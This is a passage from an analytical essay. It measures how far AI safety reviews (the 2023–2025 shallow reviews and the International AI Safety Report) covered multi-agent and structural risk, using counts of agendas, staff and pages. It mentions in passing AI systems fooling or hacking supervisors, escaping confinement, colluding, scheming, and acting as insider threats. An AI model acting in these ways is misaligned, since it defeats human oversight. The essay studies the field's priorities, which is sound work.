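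He doubted CLR's work for different reasons. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at about 70%, but the chance of AI systems deliberately causing vast suffering at less than 1%. He also doubted that abstract decision theory would help with alignment. Lifland was sceptical for similar reasons, though he put the chance of such suffering nearer 5%. As in Larks's reviews, CLR's focus on suffering counted against it with readers who might have cared about conflict between AI systems.

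Larsen and Lifland gave no governance organisation an entry. They left out the Centre for the Governance of AI, CSET, CSER, GCRI and the Center for Long-Term Resilience, which all had chapters in Larks's 2021 review. They noted that FHI did a lot of non-technical work but described only its group of about three people studying AI systems' incentives. The closest they came to governance was Truthful AI, a project that aimed for institutions to enforce standards of honesty for AI systems and for technical methods to meet those standards.

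Larsen did think governance mattered. In an appendix, he wrote that a good outcome required many organisations to hold back from building advanced AI until they could align it, despite economic and social incentives to go ahead. He also distinguished the extra cost of making an AI safe from whether the first developer would pay it, and said that technical research was mostly about lowering the cost. Whether a developer pays depends partly on its competitors, so Larsen had identified a structural risk but treated it as outside his subject.

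### The rules of the 2023 review

Leech and Stag published *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* in November 2023. They argued that nobody can improve how people and money are allocated without knowing how they are allocated now, and that most existing maps of the field were too old to help. Leech had entered the field about five years earlier and thought its live agendas had changed completely since then.

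The authors included an agenda if they had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it. This rule let in tiny projects, and several entries describe the work of one or two people. But the list also depended on what the authors happened to hear about, and Leech joked that he was probably a couple of months behind because he didn't go to parties. He also hadn't sought out university researchers who didn't describe their work as alignment, so the list may have missed much of the large academic literature on groups of learning agents.

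The entry template was close to the one used in 2024, but it also had a line for five tests that Yudkowsky had proposed for judging a project, such as whether it could keep secrets and whether its leaders were committed to the common good. Leech and Stag put a question mark on that line in every entry to remind readers how little people in the field knew about one another. They dropped the line the following year as clutter.

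They sorted the agendas into four groups:

1. "Understand existing models" covers tests of what trained models do and research on what goes on inside them.
2. "Control the thing" covers ways of changing a model's behaviour predictably.
3. "Make AI solve it" covers the use of AI to supervise other AI or to do alignment research.
4. "Theory" covers the nature of agents, how to keep them correctable, how they represent the world, and cooperation.

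A fifth section covers organisations with several lines of work, such as DeepMind's alignment team. Governance has no section, although Leech called 2023 "the Year of Governance and Advocacy". He praised this work but excluded it because "by its nature it gets attention".

Leech left governance out because he thought people were already noticing it, which is nearly the opposite of neglect. But he didn't apply this reason consistently. Tuning a model by rewarding or correcting its outputs, which the authors called "prosaic alignment", also got plenty of attention, and they gave it an entry with about 1,000 FTEs. The review's technical scope explains the difference better. Leech first planned to cover only alignment, but people told him this would exclude most of the work, including tests of dangerous capabilities. He widened the subject to technical safety, which included those tests but still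 excluded governance.

Leech and Stag acknowledged that this left out forecasting, monitoring of computing power, ways to verify facts about a model without having to trust its owner, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Under "Understand existing models", they included a heading for evaluations that help prepare for regulation by giving politicians shocking examples or measures they can understand. They thought this work might do more good than any other in the very short term, but listed no agendas under the heading.

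Governance and strategy made up about a fifth of the research in Larks's last two reviews. Their share fell to almost nothing in the shallow review because its compilers set a different rule, though Leech's impression was that the subject was booming.

### Multi-agent research in the 2023 review

The last heading under theory, "Understand cooperation", has only two entries, CLR, with about 15 FTEs, and the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, with about 7. FOCAL's researchers include Oesterheld and Conitzer. The lab wanted to make AI systems more cooperative so that the world would stay sane until superintelligence arrived. It also wanted to interest other academics in existential risk and to influence the study of game theory for AI while the field was still new. The only critique in its entry is FOCAL's own, that the plan was "not clearly relevant to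 superintelligent AI".

Two more entries, with about four FTEs each, belong to Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group that includes Jan Kulveit. One is a theoretical project on hierarchical agency, which concerns agents made up of smaller agents, as a company is made up of people. One of the group's questions was how to stop a larger system from wiping out its human-friendly parts. Leech and Stag put the project under "Understanding agency".

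The group's other entry, under "Understand existing models", covers experiments on interactions between language models, including how they manipulate each other and resolve conflicts. The group hoped that a large collection of models might be easier to predict than one model, because individual details average out. The entry says the group wanted to direct research towards interactions in future large systems, "in contrast to the current singleton focus". A singleton here is one AI with no serious rivals, so the phrase repeats the criticism that the field had adopted the single-agent picture. The group has a stake in the matter, and Leech disclosed that he often worked with them.

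More work on cooperation is scattered through the end of the post, which lists the AI Objectives Institute, with seven researchers, among organisations with miscellaneous efforts. The institute studied how AI could help groups make decisions and hold institutions to account, and it hoped to learn about alignment from how regulation constrains companies. Its entry lists Grietzer and Jha, who distinguished the six meanings of "alignment", among others.

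An appendix for organisations that support research lists the Cooperative AI Foundation, with three FTEs and about £2.4 million. Its entry gives one example of work it wanted to fund, methods that let an AI bind itself to a promise but can't be used to make threats. The appendices were originally a separate post, *Appendices to the live agendas*, and the main index had only a note that the foundation had moved there. The appendices describe Encultured only as "making a game", under "Meta, mysteries, more", and don't mention that the company was about multipolar failure.

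One commenter asked Leech and Stag to add Metagov, a network of projects on governing online communities, and a research programme called "ecosystems of intelligence" under "Understand cooperation". The commenter admitted that both were more practical than theoretical, so they didn't fit well under "Theory", where Leech and Stag had put cooperation. That placement suited game theory better than work on building or testing systems of many agents.

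### How far to trust the estimates of staff

Four of the post's 55 entries outside the appendices, or about 7%, are from CLR, FOCAL and Alignment of Complex Systems. The multipolar share of Larks's 2021 review was also about 7%, but that was a share of papers and posts, so the match may be a coincidence.

The post's staff estimates add up to about 1,500 FTEs, two-thirds of them in output-based training. The four multi-agent entries add up to 30 FTEs, but the true total may be nearer 26 because both entries for Alignment of Complex Systems count the same people. Either total is about 2% of all the FTEs, or 5 to 6% if output-based training is left out. Critch would presumably prefer the second comparison, because he thought companies would pay for such training anyway.

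These figures are very rough. About a quarter of the entries have no estimate, including the one for attacking models to find their faults, and some researchers probably appear in several. CLR also worked on forecasting and on risks from malevolent people, so its 15 FTEs may not all have been studying cooperation. One reader said the group using causal models to study agents had between four and eight full-time researchers, depending on how one counted fractions of PhD students' time. Another said the post credited them with $68,000 in funding when they had received nothing. The authors guessed that the post still contained more than ten false claims.

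The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* mostly gives ranges, which reflect uncertainty better than single figures but are harder to compare. The interpretability row in the table below uses the largest single entry in each year.

| Agenda | FTEs in 2023 | FTEs in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CLR | 15 | 10–50 |
| FOCAL | 7 | 1–10 |
| Hierarchical agency | 4 | 1–10 |
| Interactions between language models | 4 | Inactive |
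| Pluralistic alignment and collective intelligence | No entry | 10–50 |
| Evaluations of capabilities | About 63 | 100+ |
| Interpretability | 80 | 100+ |
| Output-based training | About 1,000 | 1,000+ |

The four active multi-agent agendas of 2024 therefore had between 22 and 120 FTEs in total. These estimates are too rough to show whether the research grew. Larsen and Lifland had put CLR at 5 to 10 FTEs in 2022, so the three estimates together would suggest rapid growth, but most of the difference could be guesswork. The estimates can support comparisons between agendas of very different sizes. Even if the four multi-agent agendas had 120 FTEs, output-based training had at least eight times as many people.

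The lists of funders suggest that this small area depended on few funders. In 2023 Polaris Ventures is listed as a funder of FOCAL and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and, with a question mark, of CLR. By 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation was itself funding FOCAL. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, appears in many of the table's other entries but in none of the multi-agent ones in either year. The lists are incomplete, but if they are roughly right, one funder's withdrawal could have ended much of the research under "Understand cooperation".

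### What changed in 2024

Stephen McAleese, David Mathers and a writer called jordinne joined Leech and Stag for the 2024 review. The team kept the four groups of agendas and added "Safety by design", for attempts to avoid deep learning, the method behind current AI. The section for organisations became "Miscellaneous". They started from the previous year's list and set aside agendas that had produced nothing public. They also searched preprints and conference papers for work that hadn't appeared on the field's own forums. They described their test for inclusion as "vibes", meaning whether the work seemed relevant to them.

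"Understand cooperation" was still listed under theory, a year before *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gave multi-agent research a new section. The heading still included CLR and FOCAL, along with a new entry on pluralistic alignment and collective intelligence. Pluralistic alignment tries to make AI reflect the values of many people instead of one user or developer, while collective intelligence here means using AI to help people coordinate. Critch had rated similar work highly in 2020, under the name "computational social choice". The heading also included a new short list of papers on alternatives to utility theory, the standard way of representing what an agent wants.

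The work on interactions between language models moved to the "Graveyard", a list of agendas that the authors knew to be inactive. It had been the only agenda whose stated purpose was to turn researchers away from the singleton focus, and it lasted one edition. But the authors still listed papers on several systems at once among that year's outputs for attacking current models. "Miscellaneous" includes a programme that gave academics $18 million for safety engineering. One of its projects, "Neurosymbolic Multi-Agent Systems", may be another example, but the title alone doesn't show whether the project was about risk.

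The 2024 review has roughly 60 entries, depending on how one counts OpenAI's teams. Four are multi-agent by the rule used for the donor reviews, so their share is still about 7%. The share held steady because pluralistic alignment appeared in the year that the language-model experiments dropped out. Pluralistic alignment is mostly about conflicting human values, whereas the experiments were mostly about conflict between machines, so coverage of conflict between machines fell.

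### Thirteen problems and few about rivals

For most entries in 2024, the authors guessed which of thirteen "orthodox" alignment problems the work might help solve. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, had drawn up the list. Most of the problems are about keeping control of one very capable system. For example, a superintelligence might fool its supervisors, or an AI might escape confinement.

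Two of the thirteen problems involve several AI systems or developers. In one, superintelligent AIs strike a bargain over values in which humans can't take part as equals. In the other, someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first, and fear of this drives a race. None of the thirteen is about AI systems harming people by fighting each other. The authors therefore matched CLR to problems such as the difficulty of specifying human values, although their entry on CLR says it measures properties related to catastrophic conflict.

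The 2024 review treated the problem of an unsafe rival as largely outside its scope, along with the problem of making sure that decisive interventions with AI are fair and sane. It matched only pluralistic alignment to the first problem and five agendas to the second, including the British and American AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models. In the 2023 review, each institute had a single line in an appendix. In 2024 each had a full entry with 10 to 50 FTEs, and the British entry gave the institute's purpose as enabling "sensible governance". Some governance work could therefore be included if the people doing it were running technical tests.

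Otherwise the authors again omitted technical governance, policy and activism, and said that this left out even more than it had the year before. MIRI fell out of scope because it had turned to governance. If ten of its researchers moved from technical research to governance, the review would show ten fewer people in AI safety. More people were likely to make such a move, because the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours had made governance research its top recommendation, after four years of ranking technical safety first.

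Readers also pointed out gaps unrelated to policy. Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts, noticed that his agenda was in the 2023 review but missing from the new one, and it was restored. An unfunded independent researcher working on basic game theory asked to be added to the spreadsheet. Another reader proposed a new heading, "Understand safety" or "Understand ourselves", for research on caste systems and other social arrangements that were dangerous before AI and might become more dangerous. It would have been the closest heading to structural risk in either edition.

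A researcher in collective intelligence accepted that the subject wasn't really technical AI safety, but objected to the authors' judgement that it would help mainly if alignment proved easy. The researcher thought human coordination would matter more if alignment was hard. Asked whether the agenda's two problems were an unsafe rival and unfair interventions, the researcher replied that those were only the parts of the agenda visible from a framework built around avoiding disasters. The entry lists both problems and still gives the target case as "optimistic".

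## The 2025 shallow review and its multi-agent section

In the first two shallow reviews, "Understand cooperation" was the last heading under theory. Leech and a larger team published the third, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, in December 2025, and gave the subject a main section called "Multi-agent first". Neither Larks nor Shah had given the subject a main section. The section has six agendas, with 62 outputs in total.

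### How the team built the index

The team began by collecting links by hand and drafting a list of agendas, based partly on the previous year's. At about 300 links they decided to automate the search. As they explained in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, their programs gathered three kinds of material:

- preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract;
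- all papers by about 120 safety researchers;
- every post on the Alignment Forum, and every LessWrong post about AI.

They added links from other people's roundups, some conferences and a year of Twitter.

This gave them about 3,300 candidates. A language model removed the links that looked irrelevant, keeping doubtful ones, and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. It missed things in systematic ways, so the team reviewed and reclassified the remaining links by hand and added many more. They kept about 800. The team also tried having a language model revise the headings to fit the papers, but the results weren't very good, so "Multi-agent first" is a heading that people chose.

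Ten friends of the team read the roughly 80-page draft, and the team then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. The team thanked at least five people named in the multi-agent section, including Oesterheld and Kulveit. Specialists therefore had some chance to correct the section, and perhaps to argue for it.

The search terms probably affected this subject more than most. An economist who studies collusion between pricing programs may never write "AI safety" or "AI alignment", in which case their paper would reach the index only if they were one of the 120 researchers or someone on the team happened to see it.

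A reader from AE Studio pointed out that the review listed three of the company's outputs under titles that didn't exist, although the links led to real work. The reader suspected that a language model had made up the titles. Such errors don't change a count of outputs, but they may distort a count that relies on titles to decide what each paper is about.

### Why there were so many more links

The 2023 review had about 200 links and the 2024 review about 300. The team explained the rise to 800 in 2025 by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." They estimated that the field was growing around 20% a year, but didn't specify whether they meant people, papers or money. If papers grew at that rate, 300 links would have become 360, and the other 440 would have come from looking harder.

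The number of multi-agent outputs was therefore bound to rise in 2025, even if nobody had become more interested in the subject, so their share of all outputs is a better measure of interest.

### The six agendas

| Agenda | Outputs | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | 8 | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | 8 | 5–10 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10–15 |
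| Aligned to who? | 9 | 5–15 |
| Aligning what? | 13 | 5–10 |

"Theory for aligning multiple AIs" covers attempts to predict how AI agents will behave towards one another. It includes evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. One output is about language models that become misaligned from competing for audiences. Another, by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, is about programs that decide what to do by simulating each other. These are closely related to the programs in Critch's 2016 paper that read each other's code.

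The team argues for this agenda on the grounds that strategic AI agents may first appear in a world that already contains many of them, while "traditional AGI safety" concentrates on individual agents and idealised decision theory. Critics had described the field in much the same way for years.

"Tools for aligning multiple AIs" is the practical counterpart. Researchers build simulated societies of AI agents, test how the agents behave in groups and look for ways to audit such groups in the real world. The outputs include a paper on collusion between AI agents in social systems and a proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues for infrastructure that AI agents would use.

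The other four agendas are mostly about what an AI should be aligned to. Researchers on "Aligning to context" want an AI to fit its role in good human practices and institutions instead of maximising a separate goal. For example, designers of an AI for a hospital ward would have it learn what a good colleague does there instead of trying to write down a score for patient welfare. One output tests whether AI can capture how people make moral decisions about who should receive a kidney.

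"Aligning to the social contract" borrows from liberal political philosophy, which looks for civic rules that people can share even if they disagree about what makes a good life. Its outputs include a paper by O'Keefe and colleagues on designing AI agents to obey the law. O'Keefe had earlier proposed the Windfall Clause.

"Aligned to who?" covers ways to take different values and cultures into account, often by democratic means. One output is a large dataset of people's differing preferences about AI answers.

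"Aligning what?" is the most ambitious. Its researchers treat markets, cultures, institutions and the separate drives inside one AI as things that can be aligned or misaligned. This is close to Critch's idea of processes that continue regardless of which agents take part, and the outputs include a post by Critch on the multiplicity thesis.

### Working out the share

The review has no total for its outputs, but it lists a number beside each agenda and most of the big companies. These numbers add up to 826.

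| Main section | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety, with model psychology, better data and goal robustness | 222 | 27% |
| White-box safety, or interpretability | 202 | 24% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 22% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent first | 62 | 7.5% |
| AI companies | 54 | 7% |
| Make AI solve it | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 13 | 2% |

The six multi-agent agendas have 62 of the 826 outputs, or 7.5%. The two that are strictly about several AI systems have 24, or 2.9%. Evaluations have about eight times as many outputs as those two agendas, and interpretability has slightly more than evaluations. Red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) has 57 outputs, nearly as many as the whole multi-agent section.

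The six counts are the same in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Multi-agent first*, the section's page on the website, and the figures in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) also add up to 183. But these are counts of listings, and a single work can be listed more than once. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* and *Distributional AGI Safety* each appear twice in the multi-agent section, so it has about 59 different works.

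The rest of the index also lists some papers more than once. *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of how language models could become insider threats, accounts for four of the 826 entries, one under Anthropic, one under evaluations for scheming and two under red-teaming. Many of the companies' other outputs are also listed again under an agenda. Leaving out the companies' 54 outputs reduces the total to 772 and raises the two shares to 8.0% and 3.1%, so repeated listings have little effect on either share.

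Classification matters more, because two of the 24 outputs, judging by their titles, aren't really about how AI systems interact. One is a method of training on human preferences that borrows ideas from multiplayer games, and the other is a set of questions testing a model's reasoning about decision theory.

The index also lists multipolar work under other headings. Agent foundations includes a paper by Cole Wyeth and colleagues on the grain of truth problem, which Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein worked on in 2016. Three more outputs are under evaluations: a study of scheming between language models, a test of how models collaborate and deceive each other in a race, and an experiment with agents in moral dilemmas where their interests conflict. "Aligning what?" has at least three more, including the post *Multipolar AI is Underrated*.

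Removing the two doubtful outputs and adding these seven gives 29, or 3.5% of the 826. The four multi-agent agendas of 2024 included pluralistic alignment, so a fair comparison should probably also include the nine outputs of "Aligned to who?", which brings the total to 38, or 4.6%. Reading every paper would change the count by a few, but reaching 10% would take more than 40 additional outputs.

The share of agendas is easier to compare with earlier years. Multi-agent research made up about 7% of the entries in both 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it made up six of the 74 agendas, or 8%. The share is 5% without "Aligning to context" and "Aligning to the social contract", which are mainly about what one AI should value. The subject moved up to a main heading in 2025, but its share of the index stayed about the same.

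The team said evaluations now had a main section because there were so many of them. They gave no such explanation for promoting "Multi-agent first". Its size doesn't explain the promotion, so they may have wanted readers to notice the subject, or may have found that its agendas no longer fitted under theory once they included testing tools and democratic procedures.

### New work and new headings

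The team described the 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". Researchers whose organisation once had its own entry might now appear under several headings, so they are easier to follow by name than by heading.

| People or subject | Earlier place | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld and Conitzer of FOCAL | FOCAL's entry under cooperation | Theory and tools for multiple AIs |
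| CLR | Its own entry under cooperation | Not named in the section |
| Kulveit's group | Hierarchical agency, under theory | Theory for multiple AIs; "Aligning what?" |
| Pluralistic alignment | Its own entry under cooperation in 2024 | "Aligned to who?" |
| AI Objectives Institute | Organisations with miscellaneous efforts in 2023 | Theory for multiple AIs; "Aligned to who?"; "Aligning what?" |
| Critch | His company Encultured, in an appendix in 2023 | Theory and tools for multiple AIs; "Aligning what?" |

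Much of the section therefore rearranges familiar groups. Even the two headings that look newest, "Aligning to context" and "Aligning to the social contract", have a forerunner in the short list of papers on alternatives to utility theory in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which appears under both headings, dates from August 2024, before the period the new review was meant to cover.

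The agendas also share people. All ten names under "Aligning what?" appear again under "Theory for aligning multiple AIs", and so do seven of the nine under "Tools for aligning multiple AIs". The staff estimates for the six agendas add up to 40 to 65 FTEs, but this total must count some researchers two or three times. The range for the four agendas of 2024 was 22 to 120 FTEs. The estimates are not evidence of a rise or fall in the number of people working on the subject.

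Most of the papers are new, and some of their authors were new to this part of the index. Research on interactions between language models had gone to the "Graveyard" in 2024, but it returned through other people's work, including a paper by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli on how social conventions and shared biases emerge in populations of language models. A review that counts agendas can easily miss research that continues after an agenda has ended.

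If the reviews' lists of funders are right, the research also depended on a wider group of donors by 2025. The first two reviews did not mention Open Philanthropy in their multi-agent entries, but the 2025 review lists it, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, as a funder of the tools agenda. It also lists DeepMind as a funder of four of the six agendas and the Cooperative AI Foundation as a funder of three.

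None of the six entries lists critiques, although many entries elsewhere do. Christiano's replies to Critch and Larks's doubts about the production web were obvious candidates. The team warned that technical critiques are rare and that it had probably covered them poorly, so the omission may be an oversight. Still, a newcomer who met the subject through this index wouldn't learn that anyone had argued against giving it priority.

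### Two works that gave the subject a shape

Researchers published two long works in early 2025 that set out what could go wrong in a world of many AI systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, wrote the first technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation. They had more than 40 co-authors, including Clifton, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Kulveit. They distinguished three ways for a group of AI systems to fail:

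- **Miscoordination**: the systems want the same thing but don't manage to act together, as when two self-driving cars both want to avoid a crash and swerve in the same direction.
- **Conflict**: the systems want different things and fail to reach a deal that would have been better for both.
- **Collusion**: the systems cooperate when people would rather they didn't, as when rival pricing programs keep prices high.

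Hammond and colleagues also described seven factors that make these failures more likely. One is that an agent may be unable to make a promise that others will believe. Another is that competition may favour agents with dangerous traits, even if no developer intended those traits.

The other work is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four others, including Krueger, who had written ARCHES with Critch. It argues that economies, governments and cultures need people, which gives people some influence even where their formal rights are weak. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the same jobs better or more cheaply, each institution has a reason to use it and becomes a little less dependent on people.

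The losses could also reinforce one another. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, who would then find it harder to protect their place in the economy. Kulveit and his co-authors argued that people might permanently lose control of their future in this way, without any AI system plotting to take it. This is almost exactly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structural risk. Christiano's earlier objection, that people with aligned assistants could see the problem coming and agree to stop it, also applies here. Kulveit and his co-authors would answer that people would be losing the power to enforce such agreements.

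The 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety includes both works. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is the first output listed under "Theory for aligning multiple AIs", where a reader would expect it. *Gradual Disempowerment* is the last of nine under "Aligned to who?", beside papers on political neutrality and diverse preferences. It would fit better under "Aligning what?", which covers economies and cultures and lists Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper. A reader looking for the year's main work on structural risk would have had to know its title to find it.

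### Labels made for a single superintelligence

The team again guessed which of davidad's thirteen problems, published in August 2023, each agenda might help to solve. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) calls the problems "noncanonical", describes them as belonging to one particular view of the field, and gives the number of agendas for each. The last column below comes from the labels on the six multi-agent entries.

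| Problem | All agendas | Multi-agent agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Goals misgeneralise in new conditions | 29 | 5 |
| Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 | 2 |
| Value is fragile and hard to specify | 24 | 4 |
| Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 | 2 |
| Different goals lead to the same dangerous subgoals | 8 | 3 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 | 0 |
| Correctability goes against an agent's incentives | 6 | 2 |
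| Decisive interventions should be fair and sane | 4 | 4 |
| Humans can't be full parties to a bargain between superintelligences | 3 | 0 |
| Humanlike minds or goals may be unsafe | 3 | 1 |
| Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first | 3 | 0 |
| Decisive interventions need dangerous capabilities | 1 | 0 |
| Decisive interventions may need plans nobody can understand | 0 | 0 |

The theory and tools agendas have the same three labels: misgeneralised goals, fooling human supervisors and hacking software supervisors. The last two describe what a superintelligence might do to the people and programs watching it. They can be stretched to cover several systems, since AI agents that collude might well fool a supervisor together. But none of the three labels fits the failure in Clifton's work on bargaining, where two AI systems could have the goals their owners intended and still end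 up in ruinous conflict.

Two labels, the bargain between superintelligences and the unsafe rival, involve several AI systems or developers, but none of the six multi-agent agendas has either. The bargain label is on three agendas on guaranteed safety, natural abstractions and learning theory. In 2024 the team matched pluralistic alignment to the unsafe rival, but they didn't carry this label over to "Aligned to who?". A search of the index for research on competition between developers would therefore find nothing from the multi-agent section.

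The fairness problem is the only one of davidad's problems whose agendas, four in total, are all in the multi-agent section. It includes the danger of concentrating power in the wrong hands.

The labels are only guesses, and the team didn't build the index around them. Still, they show that it can be hard to add a new subject to an old classification. The team could create a main section for multi-agent research in a year, but the list of problems that research was supposed to solve still came from people who worried mostly about a single AI system.

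### What stayed outside, and the next edition

The team didn't strictly apply its exclusion of policy, strategy and indirect risk. The review begins with a table of the big AI companies that has a row for their legal obligations. The multi-agent section includes the paper on law-following AI, an index of how power is distributed among those who shape AI, and a framework for making AI more democratic. All three could be classed as governance, and together they make up less than half a percent of the outputs.

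No 2026 edition had appeared by early October 2026, but all earlier editions came out in November or December, so this doesn't mean the series has ended. But the team expected the field to eventually become too large to list by hand, even with language models helping. When a reader offered to help with future editions, one of the authors replied that they were thinking of updating the index continuously instead of once a year, and would discuss it "once we've recovered".

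## The International AI Safety Report and its systemic risks, 2024 to 2026

The shallow reviews leave out policy and indirect risk. The International AI Safety Report, the last of the four series, has a main category called "systemic risks" for harm to society as a whole, and nearly half the risk headings in its first two editions fell under it. That share doesn't show that AI safety researchers paid a great deal of attention to social structure, because the report's writers were answering a request from governments and took much of their evidence from people who wouldn't call themselves AI safety researchers.

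### A report for governments

The nations at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The British government commissioned it and houses the secretariat in its AI Security Institute, according to the official press release for the latest edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul, and credited 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 and credited 96. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and credited more than 100.

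Governments nominate an advisory panel for each edition. Members of the first two panels came from 30 countries, including China and the United States, and from the European Union and the United Nations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, joined in 2025. The United States is not on the 2026 list. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count 29 nations for that year in a web summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

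The panel advises the writers, who have full discretion over the text. In 2024 panel members commented on the scope and then on a full draft, and anyone who still disagreed could have a dissenting note printed at the back. Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but both full editions name reviewers from companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The International AI Safety Report doesn't recommend policies. It describes its readers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may impose a useless rule if they act early or act too late if they wait for proof. A minister needs to know how likely a harm is, how bad it could be and how good the evidence is. A list of research agendas, which shows a funder who is working on what, would be much less useful. The report's mandate therefore explains why this series counts risks.

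In the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report, the writers committed to using high-quality sources and listed six signs of quality, including a clear account of methods, a fair discussion of objections, and influence in the scientific community. A new line of research has had little time to become influential, so the last of these probably led the writers to favour citing work on established subjects, such as labour economics, over research on groups of advanced AI agents.

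### The headings side by side

| Category | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; dual-use science | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
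| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour markets; global AI research and development divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour markets; human autonomy |

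The first two editions have the same thirteen topics under slightly different names, and six of them (46%) are systemic. The 2026 edition has eight topics, two of them systemic (25%). It omits five of the earlier systemic topics, along with bias, and adds human autonomy.

A topic can lose its heading and still get as many pages as before, so page counts are a useful check. The next table uses the page numbers in each edition's list of contents, which are accurate to about a page.

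| Edition | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks | Systemic share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 6 pages | 7 pages | 9 pages | 41% |
| January 2025 | 26 pages | 22 pages | 39 pages | 45% |
| February 2026 | 26 pages | 13 pages | 12 pages | 24% |

The two measures agree closely. Malicious use got the same amount of space in 2026 as in 2025, while the space given to systemic risks fell by more than two-thirds. The five topics that disappeared had filled 30 pages in 2025, 11 of them on the environment. Coverage of labour markets shrank from nine pages to five.

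In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. They warn that the European Union's AI Act uses the term differently, to mean the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

The report's definition of systemic risk is narrower than structural risk in one respect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe included the incentives under which people build AI, and a race between developers can cause harm before any system is widely deployed. The report's category used to be broader in another respect. The first two editions included cases where a chatbot repeats personal details from its training data, though the cause is closer to a malfunction than to a social arrangement.

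Other parts of the report also contain some structural material. The interim version puts its section on loss of control under malfunctions, but part of that section is about economic pressure. Bengio noted that firms might be driven to automate more and more despite bad consequences, that people might come to rely on AI agents too heavily to oversee them, and that governments, armies and courts might hand over important decisions. Critch made a similar argument in his story of the production web. Counting by heading would place all of the report's material on these risks under malfunctions.

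### Why five topics disappeared

In his closing note to the interim report, Bengio wrote that he would like the next report to discuss the global AI divide in more detail, and he promised more on the environment. The January 2025 report gave both topics more space, although the divide got only four pages. The report published a year later had no heading for either topic.

The 2026 edition says it narrowed its scope after extensive consultation. It now concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because evidence there is thinnest and careful assessment is most valuable. It leaves broader concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy to other assessments, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics that the 2025 edition covered and the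 new one doesn't.

The footnote doesn't mention market concentration or the research divide. It introduces its four examples with "such as", so the writers may have meant to include these two. But "emerging risks" doesn't explain their removal very well. Copyright disputes are mostly about how companies collect training data, and they would exist even if AI stopped improving. But market concentration depends heavily on the cost of building the most advanced systems, which the 2026 edition puts at hundreds of millions of dollars, so it arises at the frontier at least as clearly as changes in the labour market do. The writers could answer that money causes market concentration, not what AI can do, but they don't argue this when they explain the new scope.

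The politicians who introduced the 2026 edition seem to have expected more on the subject. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government was about to host the next summit, wrote in a foreword that the edition reviewed wider impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power". The first two have headings under systemic risks, but concentration of power has no heading in the report. He also called fair access to computing power and data essential, and such access was a large part of what earlier editions described as the research divide. The 2026 edition's list of key developments still covers inequality between countries, but as unequal use of AI. More than half the population uses it in some countries, compared with probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

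In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published on the day of the launch, Bengio worried that companies could use AI to create or protect monopolies and that politicians could use it to strengthen their hold on power. He thought the media and people in general gave these risks of concentrated power less attention than they deserved. He wasn't commenting on his own report, but it had just dropped a five-page section on one of the two.

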